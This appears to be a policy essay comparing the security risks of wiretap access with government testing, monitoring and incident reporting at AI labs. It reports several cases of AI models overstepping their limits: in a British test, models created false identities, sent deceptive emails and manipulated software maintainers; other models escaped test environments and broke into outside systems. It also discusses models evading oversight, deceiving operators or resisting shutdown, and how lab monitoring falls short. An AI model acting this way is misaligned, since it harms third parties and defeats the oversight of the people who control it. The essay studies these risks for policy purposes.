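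The most developed official proposal came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they accepted that governments should not have unfettered access to users' data and could not expect to gain access every time. They also said that access should not fundamentally change the trust between a company and its users. They suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an investigator to an encrypted conversation, since the company already runs the system that tells each phone who is in a chat. Each phone would encrypt its messages for the investigator as it does for any other participant, so nobody would need a master key.

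This avoids the worst problem described in *Keys under doormats*, because there is no stored key that opens years of old messages. But in 2019 a group of technology companies, civil liberties organisations and security researchers objected that apps would have to stop telling users when somebody joins a conversation, so users could no longer trust what an app told them about who was listening. An intruder who controlled the company's membership system could secretly add himself to conversations in the same way.

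Like a phone wiretap, the proposal has the company switch on access for one person at a time. It therefore shares the weakness that Salt Typhoon found, since the company would need a record of which accounts it had tapped, on systems that hackers might enter for other reasons. Levy and Robinson showed that a government can get access without weakening the encryption itself, but not that a company can keep intruders out of the systems that grant that access.

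The practical disagreement over phone networks is narrower than the rhetoric suggests. Landau wants defenders to hire testers to attack intercept systems before and during their use. In the passage that Muffett quotes, Blaze told Congress that, at a minimum, CALEA should require continuous security testing, and that carriers should keep the intercept capability off by default where no tap is active. Both would prefer less built-in access, but carriers could adopt these measures with the law still in force.

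### Encrypted messages and the rules for carriers

After the breach, the FBI and CISA advised Americans to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. EPIC's *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) lists Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage among the examples. A hacker inside a carrier cannot read these messages. The carrier usually sees only a connection to the app's servers, so its records show less about who is talking to whom.

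The advice would have protected people against the second haul and some of the first. Following it also makes wiretaps less useful, since officials can seldom read the encrypted messages they intercept. The FBI tried to reconcile privacy with wiretapping by calling for "responsibly managed encryption", which a company could undo under a court order. Andrew Crocker of EFF told The Intercept, in an article quoted on Slashdot, that police had used the same talking points for more than thirty years.

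Officials were recommending a defence against compromised phone networks in general, and CALEA lets customers use encryption that their carrier cannot undo, so the advice was not quite an admission that CALEA had been a mistake. But it weakens the claim that carriers can reliably protect communications they can read.

The FCC moved more slowly. Lawmakers had asked it to begin a formal reform of its wiretap rules, but its leaders had announced no action by November 2024, according to Nextgov's *FCC leaders skirt call for wiretap security reform* (2024). In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed that carriers write plans for managing cyber risks and certify each year that they had done so.

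The ruling relied on the requirement that an interception may begin only with lawful authorisation and a carrier employee's involvement. A hacker who starts a tap has neither, so on this reading a carrier that fails to keep hackers out has broken the law. In July, EPIC and staff from two policy groups, Public Knowledge and the R Street Institute, met with the FCC to support the ruling.

In November 2025, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority said the ruling had misread CALEA and was an ineffective way to improve security. It preferred to work with the carriers, which had agreed to patch equipment faster, tighten access controls and search for intruders more actively. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, argued that voluntary promises would not stop hackers who work for a state.

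The majority's legal argument is reasonable. Section 105 concerns interceptions within a carrier's switching premises. It covers a false tap and perhaps traffic mirroring, but it is a stretch to apply it to the theft of old billing records, which were most of what the hackers took. The majority's policy argument is less convincing, because the carriers could already have taken those voluntary steps before the breach.

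Wyden had proposed to settle the question by statute. In October 2024 he asked the FCC to write security rules for wiretap systems, and he urged the Justice Department to hold negligent companies liable and to stop seeking backdoors. The draft bill he published that December, the Secure American Communications Act, would have ordered the FCC to issue binding rules and required carriers to test their systems every year, hire independent auditors and have senior executives certify compliance. That session of Congress ended in January 2025 without acting on the bill.

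A bill from September 2026 has wider support and is less demanding. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, describes the proposal by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee. A group of officials, carriers and experts would write best practices within eighteen months of the bill passing. Companies could choose whether to follow them and whether to seek certification from an outside assessor. Cruz said that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated. That is a fair warning about detailed technical rules, but a ban on default passwords written when the hackers first used them would still be current.

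### The British order to Apple

In January 2025, while American officials were recommending encryption, the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids recipients from disclosing such notices. The Washington Post revealed the order in February and reported that it covered users worldwide.

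The demand on Apple went further than CALEA, which does not require carriers to decrypt data if they lack the means. Apple would have had to redesign the product to give itself, or somebody else, a key. The objections in *Keys under doormats* therefore apply more directly here than to phone wiretaps. A stolen key could have exposed years of backups, and other governments could have demanded the same access once it existed.

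Apple did not announce any such access. On 21 February 2025 it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, and it challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' backups.

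By then the British government had made some people's data less secure without getting what it had asked for in January. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups, so it can hand over the data under a warrant, and a hacker who gained control of the keys could read it too. New British customers could no longer prevent this.

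## Government testing and monitoring inside AI labs

Governments mostly want access to frontier AI labs to find out what a company's models can do and whether the company has them under control, whereas Britain wanted Apple's help to read customers' data. They have sought several levels of access. Officials can question a finished model, much as a customer would. They can also ask for a version with its safeguards removed, logs of how the lab uses its own models, source code, or the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Deeper access lets officials check more, but it also increases what an intruder could take.

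Most current government access to AI labs is voluntary, so it is not a mandated access point. But an intruder can use a connection a company agreed to as easily as one required by law. The European Union already has legal powers to demand access, and two American senators have proposed stronger ones.

### Questions put to a finished model

A tester with ordinary access sends prompts to the model over the internet and studies the answers. This can show whether the model can find software flaws, for example, or how easily a user can talk it out of a refusal. But such access reveals little about what the model could do without its safeguards or how the company uses it internally.

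If a model is already on sale, an intruder who stole a government tester's login would gain little more than they could get by opening an account. A login to an unreleased model would be more valuable. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was not generally available, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A tester's login would probably be easier to steal than the model's weights.

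An intruder could also save the model's answers and use them to train a copy, a technique called distillation. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused China of doing this with American models, according to Lohn. Distillation usually takes a very large number of questions, which the company should notice if it watches the tester's account.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs such tests. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In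 June an executive order added a voluntary government review of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

The White House settled the details of its testing framework with leading companies in August but did not publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieced some of them together from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The review reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though nobody has clearly defined either term. Companies submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies examine them. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a process that the government may classify. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to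 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies would know what to prepare for if the tests were published. But it also prevents independent researchers from examining the American testing arrangements the way Tom Cross examined Cisco's wiretap design, in which he was able to find weaknesses because Cisco had published it. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, told Fortune that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

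Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on the consent of the companies and of Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration reportedly dropped its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

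Voluntary oversight is unreliable because a company can leave the arrangement whenever it likes. But the company can also close the connection if it suspects a leak at the institute, a choice a phone carrier doesn't have with its wiretap interface.

### Models without their safeguards

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that block such requests. A tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have helped. Criminals and spies look for ways around safeguards, so governments want to know what a model can do without those safeguards. Developers frequently reduce or remove a model's safeguards before giving it to CAISI, according to NIST, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the tests.

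An intruder who took over this access would get skilled help with hacking, and perhaps with weapons work, from a model that does not refuse requests. Each additional agency that takes part adds more logins that could be stolen. But if the model stays on the company's computers, the company can end the misuse by cutting the connection.

The best-known accidents so far involved the models' own behaviour. In July 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hacking tasks and internet access, with key classifiers switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours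 and is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

In another case, Irregular, an outside firm, misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. Both cases show that a tester can create a danger even if no hacker ever finds the tester's access. But the British test also revealed conduct that the researchers still do not fully understand, and it is better that a government institute discovers it than that a criminal does.

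### Logs of a lab's internal use

Labs use unreleased models in their own research, often before anyone outside the lab has tested them. Logs can record what staff and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) asked for, what the agents did and which systems they accessed. An overseer can use these logs to check whether an agent exceeded its instructions and whether the lab's monitoring caught it, which can't be learned by questioning the finished model.

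The logs would be valuable to a spy because they are likely to contain research plans, pieces of code and perhaps the occasional password. Lohn points out that companies with strong hacking models hold a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, and an agent's logs might describe some of them.

Logs of customers' use would be more like a wiretap target list. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who used Anthropic's models against real victims. A lab that investigates such a user needs a record of the accounts it suspects, and a foreign intelligence service that read it would learn which of its operations the lab had noticed. Governments don't need this part of the logs to oversee a lab's research, so companies should keep it separate.

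### Source code and model weights

Source code lets an overseer check that the safeguards and monitoring a company describes actually run, and look for mistakes in how it trains its models. But an intruder who obtains the code also learns the company's methods. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on lab security, considers these methods harder to protect than model weights because an important discovery may fit in a few lines of code. She adds that a thief can use them to plan better-informed sabotage.

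Code can also expose a company's defences. Lohn notes that an accidental leak of Anthropic's code in the spring of 2026 revealed a routine meant to spoil any model trained on the company's outputs. A rival who knows about such a routine can try to avoid it.

The EU's AI Act allows this depth of access. Under Article 91, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide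 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had already obtained access to Mythos through an agreement with Anthropic, which it confirmed on 1 June, according to PPC Land (2026).

Article 92 does not mention model weights, though its phrase "further appropriate technical means" might cover them. Another article requires officials to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion is useful because years of old orders made Google's surveillance database more valuable to whoever gained access to it.

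Officials who had a model's weights could run it on their own computers, where the company cannot see their questions. They could examine its internal activity, retrain it to see which dangerous abilities return, and check that the model on sale is the one they tested. An intruder who copied the weights could do most of this too. Thiergart warns that a thief can remove the safety training and that the company then has no control over who uses the model. The company cannot disable a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen login.

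The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the US government this level of access. Developers of the largest models would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide their code, training data and weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

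Congress has not passed the bill. In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### What outside reviewers can find

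The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on private auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

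The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they did not agree on when the auditors must finish. The accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding.

An auditor cannot judge a lab's monitoring by querying a finished model, so an audit should require access to at least the lab's internal logs. If one firm audits several labs, a break-in at that firm could expose all of them. Phone carriers already face this risk when they share a contractor to run their wiretaps. Labs also hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to offend a client.

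The best public evidence that outsiders are still worth letting in is the work of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). It reviewed a February version first and then a revised one, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. In May it described a similar sequence for a report on automated research (METR 2026). METR's questions may well have prompted the changes, though Anthropic could have made some on its own.

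The clearest example is METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

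In the same review, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's public report did disclose at least one lapse, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists as "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". But a company that decides what to publish will seldom include the worst lapses it knows about.

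Any account of what a lab's monitoring misses could also help an attacker, so labs have a legitimate reason to keep some of this material private. A regulator who sees it has to protect it as carefully as the lab does. Reviewers can reduce the need to publish it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that its redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to mislead them.

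### How well labs resist state hackers

The extra risk from government access depends partly on whether spies can already steal the same material from the lab. Public evidence suggests that a determined state often could.

RAND, a research institute, has proposed five levels of security for AI labs. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and some dishonest employees, and one at level 5 could withstand a state that had made it a priority target. Labs do not publish their levels, but in May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs had nearly completed level 2 and were working towards level 3. She thought a few might have reached parts of level 4 and that some were much further behind. As an example of the danger from insiders, she mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

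*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) summarises a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The report describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and Chinese-made parts that could provide a hidden way in. It also suggests that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including model weights. Arnold argues for much stricter security and gives no example of stolen weights, so the last claim deserves caution.

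Neither source is recent by the standards of the AI industry, and the labs may have improved. But in April 2026, Lohn still described many American AI companies as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and said that few laws set specific security requirements for them. State laws in California and New York require incident reports but describe the necessary defences only in abstract terms. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group ARI, adds that the government has not designated AI as critical infrastructure, a step that would help the industry share information about threats and develop common standards.

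If these accounts are roughly right, a government tester's login would rarely be a spy's easiest way into a lab, just as wiretap systems were probably not Salt Typhoon's way into the carriers. The greater risk is that oversight puts valuable material in a second location. Government networks are not obviously safer than the labs' networks, as the 2026 intrusions into systems used by the FBI and the CIA showed.

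Stronger lab security could also conflict with outside testing. Thiergart wants labs to make their systems radically simpler, because complexity gives attackers more places to enter. Reaching level 5 might require an air gap, which cuts a system off from outside networks. She asks whether a lab could then still let anyone use its models. With an air gap, testers would also have to go to the lab, because they could no longer connect to the models remotely.

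### Remote access, site visits and copies

When testers use a model over a remote connection, the weights stay with the company, which can log every question and close the account. An intruder who breaks into the tester's computers can do only what the tester could do. But the company may see the questions, so an official who wants to know whether a model can improve a classified weapon design cannot send the design to the company's server. The company could also, in principle, give testers a better-behaved model than the one its own staff use.

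Officials who visit a lab can read code and logs on the company's machines and leave without a copy. Hackers then have no permanent connection to exploit and no second copy of the data to steal, so visits are the best choice for most source code and internal logs. However, visits take more time than remote tests, and the lab has to guard against visitors who are careless or secretly work for someone else.

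Officials have the most independence when they hold a copy of the weights, but the model is then only as safe as the less secure holder keeps it. A classified network should offer better protection than the unclassified FBI network that intruders entered. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, although NIST's announcement does not specify whether companies copy weights to government computers. The August framework reportedly requires high-security environments for submitted models, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on access by the company's own employees. As the wiretap systems showed, such logs would help only if somebody reads them.

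Arnold would go beyond occasional tests. He wants the riskiest models to run in secure data centres that the government audits, with federally vetted staff. Thiergart objects that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign engineers in critical positions.

A government could also station officials at labs permanently, as the US nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors at power plants. A resident inspector could notice what a company leaves out of its reports and check access logs every week. But the job would require broad and continuous access, and a foreign intelligence service could exploit that access by recruiting or deceiving just one person.

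Continuous monitoring of computing use would reveal much less. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud providers keep records of their largest customers and report very large training runs to the government. Providers can see how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, without reading the code or the weights. Like a phone company's metadata, these records would leave out the content. They could alert officials to a large training run that a lab had not declared, but would not show what the resulting model can do. An intruder would learn when and where a lab was training its next model, which would help them time sabotage. A lab that owns its data centres could leave a run out of its records, which is one reason some researchers want to build the monitoring into the chips.

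## Reporting AI incidents to government

Governments can also learn of problems at an AI lab without direct access to it by requiring the lab to report incidents in writing. California and the European Union already do this, and several bills in Congress would create a federal requirement. A written report gives hackers little help in breaking into the lab. But an office that receives reports from every lab would hold a record of what has gone wrong at each one that someone could steal.

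### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, a legal database, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may amend a report as they learn more.

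The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of the model. The largest developers must also send the Office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. A spy would probably find these summaries more useful than the incident reports.

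New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies that sign the code also agree to give the AI Office an analysis of the causes, so European reports should contain more information useful to attackers than Californian ones.

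The United States has no equivalent federal law. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country lacks a formal way to learn when something goes wrong. He introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June. In July LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed no other sponsor and showed the bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PYMNTS cites a Reuters report that Moran thought a separate bill might move faster than a reporting rule inside a larger package. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from July, also includes incident reporting, and the office of Rep. Obernolte, its sponsor, says it would set one national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. (The AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns shutting models down, has a reporting duty of its own.)

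Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, which would decide which models and companies the law covers. It doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. Developers would have to report:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown;
- credible attempts to steal model weights, whether or not they succeed;
- abilities that could seriously help people attack important software or make weapons of mass destruction;
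- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- near misses that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent.

Each report would have to include any known "attack vector, system vulnerability, safeguard failure" or other cause. A developer that failed to comply could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation.

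An incident at OpenAI suggests what such a report might contain. *AI models are escaping their cages* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an opinion piece that supports Moran's bill, describes how the company's models escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident to the Commerce Department within a week, including the flaw if the company had found it. The software's maker might not have fixed the flaw by then.

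### Breaking into the lab and stealing the reports

An intruder in a wiretap system can read the target list and, with enough privileges, start a tap. Incident reporting carries much less risk of unauthorized actions like this, because the lab sends the agency documents without giving it a login, a connection to the lab's network or any way to command the lab's computers. Someone who took over the agency's inbox could read the reports and perhaps delete them, but could not use it to copy a model's weights or alter the model.

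Reporting still carries some risk for the lab, because regulators follow up with questions. An intruder who controls an official's email could reply to a genuine report with malware attached, and the lab's staff would have good reason to open it. Moran's bill would also let the Commerce Department inspect a developer's records and demand documents, so the agency could hold more of the lab's secrets. A lab can reduce the danger from fake requests by confirming requests by phone and opening attachments on an isolated computer.

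The lab can do very little about theft from the agency. A hacker could learn from a stolen report which safeguard failed and how. Reports of near misses would be especially useful to a hacker, since only luck or somebody else's action prevented harm, and another attempt might succeed if the lab has not fixed the weakness. The Commerce Department would hold reports from all covered developers. It could share them with police and intelligence agencies, and it would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each one, within 48 hours in urgent cases.

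The bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests and mostly bars governments from using them to regulate or prosecute the company that sent them. These protections should make companies more candid, which helps the regulator but also makes the reports more valuable to a thief. The bill requires the Commerce Department to protect sensitive information but leaves the method to the department, and it sets no deadline for deleting any data.

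### The intrusion into CISA's chemical-security portal

The closest precedent comes from the chemical industry. Under a federal programme that began in 2007, plants with dangerous chemicals above certain amounts had to describe their security to the Department of Homeland Security, so that officials could check that they were protected against terrorists. The plants filed this information through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online portal run by CISA, which is part of the department. A hacker broke into the portal on 23 January 2024.

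According to a letter that CISA (2024) sent to companies that June, the portal held several kinds of record. An initial survey listed a plant's chemicals and described their storage and the site's layout. A vulnerability assessment identified the most important equipment and the weaknesses around it, which might include poor training or too few resources. A security plan described existing and planned defences. Someone who had all three for one plant would know which chemicals it held, where they were and what protected them. The portal also held personal details, including some passport numbers, of employees and visitors whom the government had checked against its terrorist database.

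The hacker got in through a remote-access gateway made by Ivanti, whose products also appear in the agencies' 2025 account of how Chinese hackers entered phone networks. CISA did not say who was responsible. The intruder installed a webshell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a device over the web, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. A week earlier, it had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against two flaws in the same Ivanti product. CISA did not disclose which flaw the hacker used, according to Vumetric's *Chemical facilities warned of possible data theft in CISA CSAT breach* (2024). Vumetric also cites unnamed sources who claim the breach affected a second CISA system, the Infrastructure Protection Gateway, which the letter does not mention.

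CISA wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone had taken data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The portal's data was encrypted, and the intruder's kind of access did not reach the keys. The encryption is more reassuring than the lack of evidence, because a skilled intruder may leave no trace of copying. However, CISA was investigating its own failure, and at one point in its letter it called the break-in an "attempted intrusion", which understates it, since the attacker had been running a webshell. CISA did tell companies that someone might have seen their submissions, but it took almost five months to do so.

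The danger came entirely from the descriptions, because the intruder could not use the portal to open a valve or unlock a gate at any plant. Such descriptions can stay useful to an attacker for years because a plant cannot easily move its storage tanks, whereas an AI lab can often fix a faulty safeguard soon after reporting it.

### Reports from employees

Employees may know about incidents that their company has not reported. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger to the public. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and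 give monthly updates to the person who used it. In Europe, the AI Office opened an encrypted tool in November 2025 that lets people report anonymously and answer the Office's questions. Moran's bill does not provide a channel for employees.

The main danger with these reports is that someone identifies the sender. The sender's employer might fire or sue them. A list of senders, like a list of wiretap targets, would be worth stealing even without the reports. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find people who have access to a lab's secrets and a grievance against its management, and then try to recruit or blackmail them.

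Leaving the sender's name off a report is often not enough to hide who sent it. If only six people knew about a failed test, a detailed account of it narrows the search to those six, and the lab's access logs may show which of them opened the relevant file that week. An agency can store senders' identities on a separate system from their reports and avoid quoting a report when it questions the lab. It can also accept anonymous reports, but it is harder to judge whether these are truthful, and the agency cannot easily protect someone from dismissal without knowing who they are.

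### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Most incident reports would describe one lab's problems, but these weaknesses could affect almost everyone. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

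No reporting law appears to have required this disclosure. SB 53 would not have covered it, since the discovery had not hurt anyone. Moran's bill probably would have, because it covers abilities that could seriously help attacks on widely used digital infrastructure. The bill would have required a "detailed description".

Neither company has said how much detail the government received. If officials have the methods, a thief could steal them from government files without breaking into either lab or having an advanced model. At least one allied agency has also been told of the discovery. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery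 new and valid.

The government's first public warning was vague. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the cryptography. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, which added to the confusion. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Bitcoin's price plunged. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, a US official felt it necessary to tell people they did not need to hoard food.

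Even this vague warning revealed something, because attackers can use advice on what to replace to work out where to look. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense. Nobody in government has confirmed either account, but a foreign intelligence service can read the guidance as closely as Valsorda did.

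The case for withholding the methods is strong, because organisations cannot patch a mathematical weakness and have to replace the algorithms. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing them on their own systems until the first half of 2027. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker now that informed guesses are public. Soghoian adds that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that a panicked migration could take important systems down.

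He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret in order to exploit them. He offers no evidence that it did, but the question matters for any reporting channel because the NSA both breaks codes and protects American ones. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a December 2026 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who said the agency was considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking. They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A mandatory first look would send findings to experts who can judge them quickly, but it would also put the most dangerous ones in a single agency that has reason to keep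 them secret.

### What a safer store of reports would cost the regulator

The simplest protection is to collect less information. Someone who stole a short Californian report would learn that a lab had had an incident, but probably not how to cause another. But the regulator may not be able to tell from the report whether the lab has understood the cause, or whether two labs have the same fault. Collecting less also made it harder for CISA to warn people after the chemical portal breach. It had no authority to collect contact details for the people it had checked for terrorist links, so it had to ask the plants to pass on the warning or send it the details.

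A lab could instead send the regulator a brief notice and keep the full file for inspectors to read on its premises. This seems best for something like the cryptographic methods. But the regulator would depend on the lab to preserve the evidence. Vodafone Greece, for example, lost important logs through routine deletion and an upgrade in the middle of an investigation. The law could require labs to keep the file and give the regulator a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could then tell whether anyone had edited the file, but not whether the original was accurate.

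Offline storage would protect the reports that an agency keeps. The inbox has to be online to receive them, but staff could move each report to a disconnected system the same day, so an intruder could reach only the newest ones. However, analysts could not search old reports from their desks during an emergency, and officials would have more trouble meeting a 48-hour deadline for informing Congress. Encryption is more convenient and may well have protected CISA's data, but it does not stop an intruder who steals the login of an official with permission to read the files.

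Deletion dates limit how much an intruder can take at once. CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* notes that the chemical portal held submissions going back to 2007, even though the programme had expired in July 2023. CISA therefore still had the plants' security plans six months after the filing requirement ended, perhaps because Congress might have revived the programme. An AI regulator that deleted old reports could miss a pattern that takes years to appear, or lose evidence it needs in court. It could instead keep the date and type of each incident and delete only the technical description once the lab has fixed the problem. Other agencies would have to delete their copies too. Moran's bill already applies its confidentiality rules to any agency that receives a report, and Congress could add a deletion date to those rules.

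## Orders to shut down AI models

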